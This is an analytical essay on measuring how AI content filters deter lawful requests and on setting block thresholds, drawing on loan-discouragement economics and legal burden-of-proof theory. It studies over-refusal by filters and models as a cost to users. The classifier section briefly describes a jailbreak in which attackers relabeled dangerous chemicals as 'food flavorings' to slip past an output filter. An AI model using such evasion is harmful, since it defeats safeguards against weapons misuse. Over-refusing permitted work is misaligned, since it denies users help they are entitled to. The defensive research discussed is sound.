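Anthropic could have made this comparison after it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August. It would probably understate how many requests the old filter had deterred, because some people who gave up in June would not have heard about the update. But news of a change can also bring in curious people who try a topic once, so the company should keep counting for several months. This design is one of the least intrusive because, although the company has to sort private chats by topic, it needs only the totals and can withhold any count small enough to identify someone.

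Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied moderation on Facebook by comparing comments that scored just above and just below a threshold. To measure the effect of false positives this way, reviewers would have to confirm that the borderline requests were allowed under the company's rules, and the company would have to count later requests in the same genre, not total activity. It should also wait a day or two before counting, because a user whose request for a satirical speech was just blocked may send it three more times, while a user who got the speech has no reason to. If those retries counted, a block would seem to increase interest in satire.

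Comparing users on either side of the threshold would still miss much of the loss. Both groups have read the same complaints on Reddit, so any caution those complaints cause cancels out. A result of zero would mean only that one more borderline block makes little difference.

Comparing people on either side of an existing threshold is easier to justify ethically than running a randomized experiment, because it doesn't change how anyone is treated. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose this design partly because a randomized experiment would leave harmful posts online, and malicious users could take advantage of that. However, the company has to link each person's requests over several weeks.

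Random assignment would give stronger evidence, and both of those dangers shrink if the company limits the experiment to low-risk requests. It could slightly raise the threshold for blocking comic violence for a random half of its users, so that nobody faces more blocks than before. The experiment would exclude categories such as weapons or the sexual abuse of children. The company should keep each user in the same group for months, because people can't learn to expect fewer blocks if the threshold changes with every request.

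The groups would have to be large. If 9% of users normally ask for satire in a given month and the looser threshold raises this to 10%, the company would need about 13,500 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It should count people who leave the product as having made no requests, since dropping them from the data would hide the strongest reaction. Users might also tell one another that the filter has relaxed. People in the other group would then ask for more satire too, and the measured effect would be too small.

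During the experiment, some users would get answers that the company would otherwise have withheld, and a few of those answers could upset someone. Before starting, the company should decide how much harm would lead it to stop the experiment and tell users that it runs such tests.

A service that rents its model from another company usually can't change how often the model refuses, but it can run RAW on its existing logs. Kireyev estimates that labeling refusals costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, or $9 for the 30,000 risky ones that a medium-sized service might hold. He suggests repeating the analysis about every quarter, because the result depends on who is using the product at the time.

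RAW, as Kireyev applied it, measures whether people leave a chat. A company that can recognize its users could instead check whether they return to the genre within a month, but Kireyev warns that longer-term outcomes need a more elaborate design. One likely complication is that a user may get several more refusals during the month, and the number depends on what they choose to ask.

The method should work better for filters that check answers than for filters that check prompts, because a model writes a different answer to the same prompt each time and the filter may block only some of them. Kireyev also sees a risk of misuse, since a company could cut refusals simply to keep people chatting. He wants companies that use RAW to report the harm that refusals prevent as well as the users they drive away.

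### What economists learned from people who did not apply for loans

A company can't learn much from its logs about someone who gave up before the logs began or never tried the product. Banks have the same problem. Their records include applications and rejections, but not businesses that needed a loan and didn't apply because they expected to be refused. Economists call these businesses discouraged borrowers and have studied them for more than 20 years.

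The standard theory of discouraged borrowers, published by Kon and Storey in 2003, resembles Schauer's argument about legal error. Cowling, Liu and colleagues explain in *UK Credit and Discouragement during the GFC* that a firm applies for a loan only if its project would earn more than the effective cost of borrowing. That cost depends on the expense of applying and on how often banks mistake good firms for bad ones or the reverse. More mistakes discourage good firms and encourage bad ones. An inaccurate filter might likewise deter a satirist and encourage someone else to submit a harmful request.

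Central banks now routinely publish figures on discouragement. The European Central Bank's *Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises in the euro area* (2026) covered 5,087 firms. Among firms for which bank loans were relevant, 3% had needed one in the second quarter but not applied for fear of rejection. In total, 5% had met some obstacle, including fear of rejection and actual rejection, so fear of rejection probably accounted for more than half of those firms.

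The New York Fed found that 6.0% of US consumers in 2024 had needed credit but were too discouraged to apply, while lenders rejected 21.0% of those who did apply. The discouraged share reached 8.5% in February 2025, the highest since the survey began in 2013, according to Fortune (2025). Because the New York Fed repeats the question, it can tell whether more people are holding back, something no AI company can currently do for its users.

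A survey can also help to estimate how many of these people were wrong to expect a rejection. Akbas, Betz and Gattini (2023), in *Quantifying credit gaps using survey data on discouraged borrowers*, did this with interviews from 23,815 firms in 35 economies:

1. The interviewers asked whether the firm had applied for a loan or line of credit in the last fiscal year.
2. If it had not, they asked for the main reason. The researchers classed a firm as discouraged if it expected a rejection or objected to the interest rate, the collateral, or the size and length of the loan.
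3. The researchers used the firms that had applied to build a model that predicts rejection. From 51 possible predictors, a statistical procedure selected 18, such as whether the firm owned property that could serve as collateral.
4. They applied the model to the discouraged firms.
5. They set a cutoff that reproduced the real rejection rate among applicants, 7.8%, and counted every discouraged firm below it as a likely approval.

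In this sample, 22.2% of firms were discouraged, while banks rejected 1.2%. The model predicted that 77.2% of the discouraged firms would have been approved. About 17% of all firms may therefore have gone without a loan they could have had, roughly 14 times as many as the banks rejected.

The 17% is probably too high as a measure of mistaken fear. A firm that finds the interest rate too high may be sure the bank would lend to it. The discouraged firms may also be worse risks in ways the survey did not record. To allow for this, Akbas and colleagues raised every predicted chance of rejection by a quarter, and the share of likely approvals fell to 69.4%.

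Cowling and colleagues found far less discouragement among small British firms during the financial crisis. Of 3,089 firms surveyed between December 2008 and February 2010, 82 were discouraged, or 2.65%. They estimate that 55.6% of these, only about 46 firms, would have got a loan if they had applied. On average, the discouraged firms were smaller and performed worse than even the firms that banks had rejected, and the researchers advise governments not to aim their small-business policies at them. Many of these firms may have been right to think their chances were poor.

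Estimates of discouraged borrowing can differ widely within the same country. *An empirical examination of discouraged borrowers in the UK* (2018) puts the share of discouraged borrowers at 9.3%. In *The latent demand for bank debt* (2012), Freel, Carter and colleagues found twice as many discouraged firms as rejected ones in Britain, whereas Cowling and colleagues found fewer than half as many. The surveys covered different years and kinds of firm, and estimates also depend on how discouragement is defined. The Canadian study *Discouraged Borrowers*, by Riding, Legendre and colleagues, counted only creditworthy firms and found too few cases among tens of thousands of business histories to compare male and female owners.

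Some "discouraged" firms also knew more about their chances than the word suggests. *Borrower discouragement* (Rostamkalaei, Nitani and Riding, 2018) studied owners who did not apply for a loan because a lender had told them informally that it would refuse. Something similar happens when a user stops asking for text about politicians because a chatbot has said, rightly or wrongly, that it never writes about them.

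### Adapting the loan questions to a filter

Fed Communities' *Key insights from the 2025 Small Business Credit Survey* separates firms whose needs were met, firms that applied but got less than they needed, and firms that needed money but did not apply. A survey about filters could use similar categories, asking people whether they got the help they wanted, asked but were blocked, or wanted something but did not ask.

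The survey would then ask people in the last group for their main reason. Expecting a block should be a separate option from other motives, such as privacy or poor answers, because combining them would inflate the result, as it probably did for loans. The survey should also ask what led people to expect a block, because the company should respond differently to a block the person experienced, a chatbot's description of its own rules and a complaint on Reddit.

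Researchers who study filters can ask survey respondents to write down a request they held back, then compare it with the company's policy and submit it to the product several times. This gives them a large advantage over economists who study firms that never applied for a loan. Those economists have to predict the bank's decision, because nobody can submit an application on a firm's behalf.

| Result of the test | What it means | What might help |
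|---|---|---|
| The policy allows the request and the product answers it | The user expected a block that would not have come | Clearer information |
| The policy allows the request and the product blocks it | The user correctly expected a false positive | A better filter or a higher threshold |
| The policy forbids the request | The rule deterred the user | A different policy, if the rule is a bad one |

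If most held-back requests gave the first result, a more accurate filter would bring few people back unless they heard about it. The test is imperfect because people may write a politer version for a researcher than they would have typed in private. The filter may also have changed since they gave up, and some companies apply stricter filters to accounts with earlier violations.

A small business owner will probably remember deciding not to apply for a $50,000 loan, but few people remember a limerick they nearly asked an AI to write three weeks ago. The survey should therefore cover only the past few days or ask people to keep a diary. It should ask about tasks before it mentions filters, because a question like "Have you censored yourself?" encourages people to say yes. The sample must include former users, so emailing current customers isn't enough. People who don't want to write down a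 sensitive request should be able to pick a broad topic instead.

### Notes from users and panels across tools

Researchers can also ask people about a chat soon after it ends. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that lets users paste a link to a ChatGPT conversation, explain what they wanted and how it went, and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. In a two-week pilot, 26 college students submitted 206 reports, of which the researchers could analyze 194.

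Students reported a failure of some kind in 45 of the 194 conversations, about 23%, even though the average rating was 4.19. One student's transcript looked like a productive session, with 16 follow-up messages and a rating of 4 out of 5, but the student noted that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges, so a company that treats long chats as a sign of interest may be counting struggling users as interested ones.

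Another student "got frustrated and then just resorted to simple tasks" that ChatGPT handled well. A study of filters needs to detect this pattern, although no filter was involved in this case. In the company's logs, the student's later chats might look successful.

The pilot doesn't show how many failures a careful reader would have missed. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating pointed to one, which made users' reports essential by definition. The 23% is also a share of conversations that students thought worth reporting. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding a random sample of chats to compare with the ones people choose to report.

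The results provide almost no evidence about filters. The students were asked not to submit sensitive conversations, and the only failure in the category for refusals and technical limits concerned work in Google Docs. But other researchers can change the questions on the form and could add one about requests the person decided not to make.

Such an extension could also help measure displacement if it covered more than one chatbot. When ChatGPT blocks a speech at 10:00 and the user asks Grok for it at 10:05, OpenAI's records show an abandoned request, while a panel covering both tools would show a completed one. MonitrLLM accepts only ChatGPT links so far, although Ojewale and colleagues say adapting it to another chatbot requires only a small change.

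A panel would probably undercount displacement. A browser extension can't record activity in phone apps or in most models that people run on their own computers, and people who moved to those models for privacy are unlikely to volunteer. The study may also deter volunteers from making embarrassing requests, because they know researchers are watching. A panel also gives researchers a fuller picture of a person than any single AI company has. Researchers could measure displacement using only the time, tool and broad topic of each request, and leave the text on the user's computer.

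### The privacy cost of recording drafts

An AI company could look for unmade requests by counting the drafts people type and delete, without recording the text, as Das and Kramer did on Facebook. It could then check whether users who were wrongly blocked delete more drafts afterward than similar users who got an answer.

Like the Facebook figures, the count would include drafts that people abandoned for other reasons and miss ideas that nobody typed. The company would also need the text to tell a satire of the mayor from an unfinished recipe, which would mean keeping words that the user had decided not to share.

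No study in this report tests whether recording drafts makes people more cautious, but fear of exposure seems to have deterred some Wikipedia readers in 2013 and the woman who wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage. If users learn that a company keeps deleted text, some will stop typing sensitive requests. The company would then see fewer deleted drafts and might conclude that people had become less afraid of its filter.

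A company could reduce the intrusion by having software on the user's device label each draft with a broad topic, discard the text and send only the topic. It could protect people further with randomized response, a technique developed for surveys on embarrassing subjects. For example, each week the device tosses a virtual coin. On heads, it reports truthfully whether the user deleted a draft about politics. On tails, it tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the user did.

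A quarter of all devices will therefore report "yes" by chance, and only half report the truth. If 30% report "yes", the estimated share of users who deleted a political draft is

2 × (30% − 25%) = 10%

A single "yes" proves little about the person who owns the device. But the estimate is also less precise, so the method needs many users. The protection weakens if the same device reports every week, and users have to believe that the software works as the company describes.

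Asking for consent protects participants but introduces its own bias. MonitrLLM collects only what participants submit, identifies participants by a random code and lets them delete a report at any time. The instruction to leave out sensitive conversations protected the students further but removed the requests that a study of chilling effects would most need.

Before recording drafts widely, a company could test whether recording deters people from sending requests. It could turn on draft counting for a random half of a group of volunteers, tell each half truthfully what it records, and compare how many sensitive requests the two halves send. If the recorded half sends fewer, recording is causing some of the deterrence it was meant to measure. Even with these precautions, recording drafts is the least attractive of the seven designs, because it intrudes the most and its results are among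 the hardest to interpret. A survey about what people held back is less intrusive because they can decide how much to reveal.

### Figures a company could publish

A company could let outsiders estimate much of the hidden loss without releasing any chats. Every quarter, it could publish these figures for each broad topic:

- how many requests people made, and how many different people made them
- the shares that a filter blocked and that the model itself refused, reported separately
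- the estimated false-positive and miss rates, based on reviewers' checks of random samples of blocked and passed requests against the policy in force
- the share of wrongly blocked users who returned to the topic within 30 days, and the same share for users whose requests narrowly passed
- the share of people in an independent survey who held back a request because they expected a block, how many of those requests the product would have answered, and how many people got the help elsewhere
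- the date of every change to the filter or the policy

The breakdown by topic matters most. In the opening example, the overall false-positive rate falls from 5% to 3.3%, but the rate for satire stays at 20% while the number of satire requests drops by half. A reader who sees both satire figures can tell that the filter has not improved and has reason to ask why satire requests fell. The cause might be harmless, such as the end of an election, so the survey has to accompany the counts.

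Publishing the dates of filter changes would take almost no effort. Without them, users of Google AI Studio had to work out from one another's forum posts whether the filter had changed, and researchers could not tell which months to compare.

Companies may object that publishing error rates by topic would show attackers where a filter is weak. This is a good reason to combine or withhold the figures for topics such as biological weapons, but hardly a reason to withhold them for satire.

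## How to weigh false alarms against misses when setting a threshold

A company that knew all of these figures would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept to prevent one miss. A standard rule from decision theory compares the expected loss from blocking a request with the expected loss from letting it through. In its simplest form, the rule doesn't account for how users respond, so chilling effects have to be added separately.

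### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the filter blocks the request, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it lets the request through, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

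The threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the filter should block anything more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, and the filter should block even a request that has a 98% chance of being innocent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule and gives the example of a bank that sensibly declines a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

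Losses and gains need not be measured in money, but they must all be measured from the same baseline. Suppose the pothole speech is worth 1 to the satirist. If a company counts the lost speech as a loss from blocking and the finished speech as a gain from passing, it counts the speech twice and sets its threshold at about 2% instead of 1%. Elkan found inconsistent baselines in the costs published with a set of German loan data.

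The rule also assumes that the filter's score is a true probability, so that one in a hundred of the requests it scores at 1% is harmful. The documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, states this condition and adds that the data must be representative. Suppose a company trains its filter on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but only one real request in 10,000 is harmful. After Elkan's correction for this difference, a score of 99% corresponds to a real probability of just under 1%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, so the filter should let the request through.

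### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and has a false-positive rate of 0.5% will block 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. More than 98% of the requests it blocks will be harmless.

The filter is still worth using if a miss does 99 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, because the correct blocks prevent 9,405 units and the wrong ones cause about 5,000. But a filter can prevent more harm than it causes and still be too strict, so the company should judge a threshold by the extra requests each change would block. Suppose it lowers the threshold, and the filter catches two more harmful requests and blocks another 1,000 harmless ones. The filter still prevents more harm than it causes, 9,603 units against about 6,000, but the change prevents only 198 units and causes 1,000.

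If each wrong block also deters users from making four equally valuable lawful requests, a false alarm does 5 units of harm instead of 1, and the threshold rises to 5/(5 + 99), or about 4.8%. The filter above then causes 25,000 units of harm to prevent 9,405, so the company would do better to switch it off than to leave it as it is. Even one deterred request per wrong block would be enough for the filter to cause more harm than it prevents.

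The figure of four is invented but plausible. In the earlier example of satirists who gave up, users stopped making 10,000 requests while the filter wrongly blocked 3,000, which is a little over three abandoned requests per wrongful block. A real estimate should exclude requests that people complete just as well with another tool. It should also account for the possibility that people give up their least valuable requests first.

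### Kaplow's objection

Blocking can deter harmful requests too. If each correct block also prevented four equally harmful requests, a miss would have a weight of 495, and the threshold would fall back to 1%. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) bases his theory of how strong evidence should be before a court imposes a penalty on both effects, because the prospect of a penalty influences people who might do harm and people whose innocent conduct looks similar.

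Suppose a court lowers its evidence threshold slightly. Kaplow works out the benefit and the cost in parallel:

1. The expected penalty rises for both groups, by amounts that depend on how well the evidence distinguishes them. In his example it goes from 100 to 110 for a harmful act and from 10 to 12 for an innocent one.
2. The change affects only people close to their limit. Someone who gains 105 from a harmful act now stops, while someone who gains 50 had already stopped and someone who gains 500 carries on.
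3. Each harmful act that people give up saves society the harm minus whatever the person gained from it. If the harm is 300, the saving is about 195. Each innocent act that people give up costs society its benefit, here about 11.

The court should keep lowering the threshold as long as the total saving exceeds the total loss. The probability that a particular defendant is guilty does not enter this calculation directly, so Kaplow concludes that the best threshold can be far higher or far lower than a rule based on that probability suggests. The threshold should be high when the harm is small, the culprits are hard to deter and many innocent people might hold back, and low when the harm is extreme, deterrence works and few innocent acts look suspicious.

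The harm from deterring innocent people depends heavily on the size of the penalty they already face. If their expected penalty were already 60, a rise to 62 would deter acts worth about 61 each, not 11. For a chatbot, this suggests that a threshold that does little damage when a wrong block delays the user by a few seconds could do much more if wrong blocks also put accounts at risk.

A filter differs from Kaplow's main case because it stops the answer itself, whereas a court usually acts after the harm. He compares decisions of that kind to granting a license or approving a drug, and there he accepts a calculation much like the simple cost rule. Where a decision both prevents an act and changes how people behave beforehand, he adds the two calculations together. A filter does both. Suppose a slightly lower threshold blocks one more harmful request, worth 99, and 60 more harmless ones, worth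 1 each:

| Effect of the lower threshold | Nobody reacts | Only harmless users react | Both groups react |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful request blocked | +99 | +99 | +99 |
| 60 harmless requests blocked | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| 100 harmless requests never made, worth 0.5 each | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| One more harmful request never made | 0 | 0 | +99 |
| Total | +39 | −11 | +88 |

The simple rule favors the change, but if only harmless users react, the change does more harm than good. The rule can also reject a beneficial change. If the lower threshold blocked 120 harmless requests instead of 60, the total under the simple rule would be −21, but it would be +28 if both groups reacted.

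Unmade requests count half as much as wrongly blocked ones in this table because of another distinction Kaplow draws. A wrong block falls on whichever harmless request happens to look suspicious, so the loss is the average value of such requests. People who hold back by choice drop the requests they care about least, so each unmade request is a smaller loss, provided users know the real risk of being blocked. If they greatly overestimate that risk, they will drop valuable requests as well.

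Kaplow acknowledges that the quantities in his theory are hard to measure and vary with context. An AI company can measure some of them for harmless requests by changing thresholds at random, but it can hardly do the same with requests for help with a weapon. It will probably know less about which of the people making those requests its filter deters. Someone idly testing the chatbot may give up after one block, but a determined attacker will look for a way around it.

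### The case for a strict filter

The strongest reason for a low threshold is the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic gave this reason for blocking almost all biology when it launched Claude Fable 5. But the expected harm of a miss is only the harm of the catastrophe multiplied by how much the answer raises its probability. Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as losing ten billion ordinary answers. If a detailed answer about a virus raises the probability by one in a million, a miss is as bad as losing 10,000 ordinary answers, and the threshold is about 0.01%. If the same information is in a textbook and the answer raises the probability by only one in a billion, a miss is as bad as losing 10 ordinary answers, and the threshold is about 9%.

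In biology it's also hard to tell who is dangerous. Anthropic points out that scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic snake venom. People who want to misuse the model know this and can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. An innocent-looking question about toxins may be more likely to lead to harm than its wording suggests.

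Anthropic sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, possibly harmful or harmless, very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. At launch, its filter deliberately included a safety margin that covered much of the "very likely harmless" group. This can be correct under a rule that weighs the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm, because a request with one chance in 5,000 of being harmful is very likely harmless but still above a threshold of 0.01%. But nobody can reliably distinguish one chance in 5,000 from one in 50,000. To check, reviewers would have to read tens of thousands of similar requests and find out what each person did with the answer. The company therefore has to decide how wide to make the margin by judging how uncertain it is.

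Anthropic also argues that the alternative to a broad filter was a later release, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by "weeks or months". The August update came about two months after the launch, which is consistent with that estimate. Compared with a delay, biologists lost little from the broad filter, since they would not have had Fable 5 in June either way, and programmers and accountants could use the model sooner.

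This is a good argument for releasing the model with a broad filter, but not for keeping the filter broad once a better one is ready. The argument also leaves out a harm that a delay would have avoided. A biologist who runs into the filter every day in June may conclude that the model is useless for biology and not try again in August. Anthropic also earns money from an earlier release, so it has an interest in finding the argument convincing.

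Misses can silence people too. Kaplow cites the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who thought an innocent citizen should weigh the danger of being wrongly convicted against the danger from criminals whom the courts wrongly acquit. An image generator can also harm innocent people through both kinds of mistake, by refusing one user's harmless cartoon of a reporter and by letting another user make a fake photograph to humiliate her. If the photograph leads her to stop posting, the miss has suppressed lawful speech.

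Schauer preferred mistakes that favor the speaker, but that preference doesn't settle cases with speakers on both sides. Suppose a wrong block suppresses one lawful picture, and a miss leads the person targeted to withhold nine lawful posts, each as valuable as the picture. The cost rule then gives a threshold of 10%, even without counting the target's distress. Jiménez-Durán found that targets of hateful replies used Twitter more after someone reported the tweets. This supports the general argument that misses can also reduce speech, but it doesn't measure how much a person withdraws after a fake photograph, which may be far more frightening than an insult and harder to remove.

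### The case against a strict filter

The cost rule adds up losses regardless of who bears them, and Kaplow explicitly leaves questions of distribution aside. But a filter's mistakes are rarely spread evenly. When Fable 5 launched, pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers over safeguards that rerouted questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Audits have also found higher error rates for crime and horror scripts and for texts about some religions.

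The total harm from false positives depends on how they are spread across users. If a filter wrongly refuses 5,000 requests, each from a different person, most of those people will forget the refusal. If the same 5,000 refusals fall on 50 horror writers, each of them gets 100, and many will probably stop asking for horror, so more requests go unmade even though the filter's error rate is the same. A company should therefore estimate C_FP separately for the genres and groups that its filter blocks most.

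Political speech may also warrant a higher threshold for blocking. Kaplow thinks a very demanding standard of proof may be best where a government could use prosecutions against its opponents, because stifling opposition is especially harmful to society. He was writing about courts, and most filters belong to companies, but if satire of a mayor benefits the whole city, wrongly blocking it harms more people than the satirist. Kaplow also warns that officials can't easily tell in advance which cases deserve the special standard, and that the same leniency would help people who deserve punishment. Similarly, if a filter passed everything labeled political satire, people would soon put that label on threats.

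A strict filter can also push people toward tools with no safeguards. This reduces the loss from blocking lawful requests, because the user still gets an answer, but it also reduces the benefit of blocking harmful ones. If half of the people with blocked harmful requests get equally good help elsewhere, blocking prevents only half the harm, so C_FN falls from 99 to 49.5 and the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%. The people who leave may also lose protections unrelated to the original block, such as a prompt to seek help in a crisis.

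Social media offers a partial precedent. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which banning whole communities reduced their activity but sometimes produced smaller, more radical ones elsewhere. Those were mostly toxic communities, not people punished by mistake, so the studies are better evidence about harmful users than about satirists. The argument is also stronger for some harms than for others. Almost any model can write an insult, but someone designing a pathogen may need the most capable model available, so an unfiltered tool several months behind would be a worse substitute.

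### Better classifiers and a second look

Changing the threshold reduces either false alarms or misses at the expense of the other, but a more accurate classifier can reduce both. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. On 5,000 conversations from the company's chatbot, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%.

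*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that a successor flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, or about 500 requests per million instead of 3,800. In the earlier example, a false-positive rate of 0.05% would reduce the wrong blocks from 5,000 to 500. If the filter still caught 95 harmful requests, the share of correct blocks would rise from 2% to 16%.

These rates are averages over all of Claude's users. Because the filters screened for help with weapons, a chemist would run into them more often than a poet. The rates also don't apply to Fable 5's launch filter, which deliberately covered far more of biology.

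A low refusal rate could also come from letting more attacks through, so it is more useful to compare filters with one kind of mistake held constant. Cunningham and colleagues did this by setting two systems to refuse 0.1% of the chats in WildChat. The older system checked prompts and answers separately, and attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. The newer one read each answer together with its prompt, and attackers found two in 226,000. The rate fell by about half, but this could be chance, since the older rate would have produced only about four in 226,000 attempts.

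The improvement may have come from letting the filter see the prompt. Attackers had told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so without the prompt the answer looked like a recipe. Seeing the prompt should also help harmless users, because the word "execute" in an answer is less alarming when the request was for a joke about potholes, but the attack tests did not measure that.

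Instead of using the cost rule, a company can limit false alarms to a fixed share of ordinary chats, such as 0.1%, and then make the filter as secure as it can within that limit. This is practical when nobody knows how likely or how severe the harm would be, but the choice of limit still implies a view about how bad a miss is. Using the same 0.1% for insults and for nerve gas would imply that preventing either one justifies the same rate of false alarms.

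Checking every exchange closely takes a lot of computing, so Cunningham and colleagues also tested a two-stage check. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a better classifier, which determines whether to block it. A false alarm in the first stage then uses some extra computing time, but the user doesn't notice it. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which checks the model's internal calculations for signs of harmful content while the model writes. In any two-stage check, a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. If the first stage catches 98% and the second catches 97% of what it receives, together they catch about 95%.

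Improving a filter does not reduce refusals by the model itself. Many models learn to refuse from examples that pair a stock apology with a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that training on the reasons alone made models less likely to refuse harmless questions, such as where to "shoot a good photo", while safety stayed about the same. The stock apology seems to teach a model to react to alarming words instead of the meaning of the question.

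A company can also reduce false alarms by changing its policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with Fable 5. Part of the reduction came from allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. The figure therefore doesn't show how much more accurate the classifier became.

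### Making a wrong block cost less

Companies can also reduce the harm from each mistake. One way is to fall back to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a far better experience than a refusal. If the weaker model's answer keeps 80% of the value, the harm of a false alarm drops from 1 to 0.2. With the harm of a miss at 99, the threshold then falls from 1% to about 0.2%, so a fallback can justify a stricter filter. But a toxicologist who needs the stronger model may get much less than 80% of the value, and any user who takes the notice of a switch as a warning may still hold back next time.

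Similarly, a partial answer gives everything except the dangerous detail. A thriller writer could get a scene of panic in a laboratory without a usable protocol. People in Zheng and colleagues' experiment rated partial answers well above refusals, but those answers contained no notice that anything was missing. An honest version would include one explaining what was left out, so that the writer doesn't mistake a safeguard for a lack of ability.

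An explanation may help most before the user has sent anything. In the Post Guidance experiment, Reddit showed a random group of users a message if the post they were drafting broke a community's rules, for example by lacking a question mark in a forum for questions. The study covered 97,616 people in 33 communities. Those who could see the messages started 5.7% fewer posts and submitted 13% fewer, but 5.8% more of their posts were still up after 72 hours, because Reddit's automatic moderation software removed far fewer of them. The number that human moderators removed did not change significantly.

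That last figure could be a small chilling effect, or it could mean that people who fixed a post the first time had no need to start another. Their other activity in the communities did not change significantly. A chatbot could similarly warn the satirist that "execute" beside a real name may cause a block. But a missing question mark is easier to fix than a joke that a classifier misclassifies, and the same advice would help an attacker find wording that gets through, so such warnings are sensible for satire but a bad idea for weapons requests.

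Appeals can undo some of the harm of a wrong block. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* cites a 2019 study by Jhaver and colleagues suggesting that users are more likely to post again after a removal if they think it was fair. A chatbot could offer a button that sends a blocked request to a slower, more accurate check. If that check reversed a wrong block within a minute, the user would lose little and would learn that the block was a mistake. An appeal that took a week would be nearly useless for a small request, such as one for a limerick. Reviewed appeals would also give the company examples for retraining the filter, though only from users who appealed.

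Verifying users lowers the probability of harm without changing how severe that harm would be. Suppose a question about viruses from an anonymous user has a 2% chance of being malicious. If an identity check admits 80% of legitimate researchers and 5% of malicious users, the same question from a verified user has only about a 0.13% chance of being malicious. The filter can then allow verified users to ask questions that it should block for everyone else.

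The checks are burdensome, however. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organization, authority to apply on its behalf and a research purpose that fits its mission, and applicants may have to supply further documents. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions with service agreements, and OpenAI acknowledges there that standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Anthropic initially released Mythos 5.1, the version of its model with looser safeguards, only to a set of US organizations. Researchers without such access had to use less capable models for professional biology, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. Life scientists also apply for access to the newer Mythos 5.2 through a verification program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos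 5.2*.

A university laboratory can probably manage the paperwork, but a student abroad, a retired virologist or a novelist researching a pandemic may have no institution to vouch for them. Some people who qualify won't think one question is worth an application. Neither group's requests would reach the filter.

Identity checks are also not enough on their own, because someone can pass one and drift into misuse later. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) addresses this with monitoring, as part of a three-layer proposal modeled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules: institutions vouch for their researchers, software screens the biological sequences a model produces, and a monitoring system looks for behavior that doesn't match a researcher's declared purpose. But scientists often follow questions outside their declared field, and a researcher who knows that this looks suspicious may decide not to.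 The program would then create a new chilling effect among the people it was meant to free from the filter.

### Different thresholds for satire and pathogen design

Banks have reason to vary their thresholds with the amount at stake. In Elkan's example, declining an honest customer's payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount. By his figures, the bank should decline a $100 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it exceeds about 2%.

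Filters can make similar distinctions by subject and by model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 passes flagged cybersecurity requests to an older model but answers biology questions itself, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous than Fable 5 in biology.

Suppose a company sets one threshold for violent satire and another for pathogen design. All the costs below are invented, in units of one ordinary answer:

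| | Satire | Pathogen design |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a harmless answer | 1 | 10 |
| Value the fallback preserves | 0 | 5 |
| Value of lawful requests that each wrong block deters | 4 | 5 |
| Cost of a false alarm | 5 | 10 |
| Cost of a miss | 45 | 999,990 |
| Threshold | 10% | 0.001% |

A miss in the satire column might be a real threat presented as a joke. The pothole speech has perhaps a 3% chance of being a real threat, and it passes easily. A question about altering a virus's outer shell goes to the fallback model, even though its chance of being malicious is much smaller, at 0.1%.

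A single threshold of 1% would be wrong for both satire and pathogen requests. If 1,000 satire requests each had a 3% chance of being harmful, the filter would block them all, causing 4,850 in harm from false alarms to prevent 1,350 in harm from misses. If 1,000 pathogen requests each had a 0.1% chance, the filter would pass them all, allowing about a million in expected harm to avoid roughly 10,000 in harm from false alarms.

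The invented figures could be badly wrong without changing these decisions. A miss in satire would have to be more than three times as bad as assumed before the filter should block a request with a 3% chance of harm. A miss in pathogen design could be only a hundredth as bad as assumed, and the filter should still divert a request with a 0.1% chance. A company therefore doesn't need exact figures to justify two thresholds, although it would need better ones for a borderline subject such as advice on common poisons.

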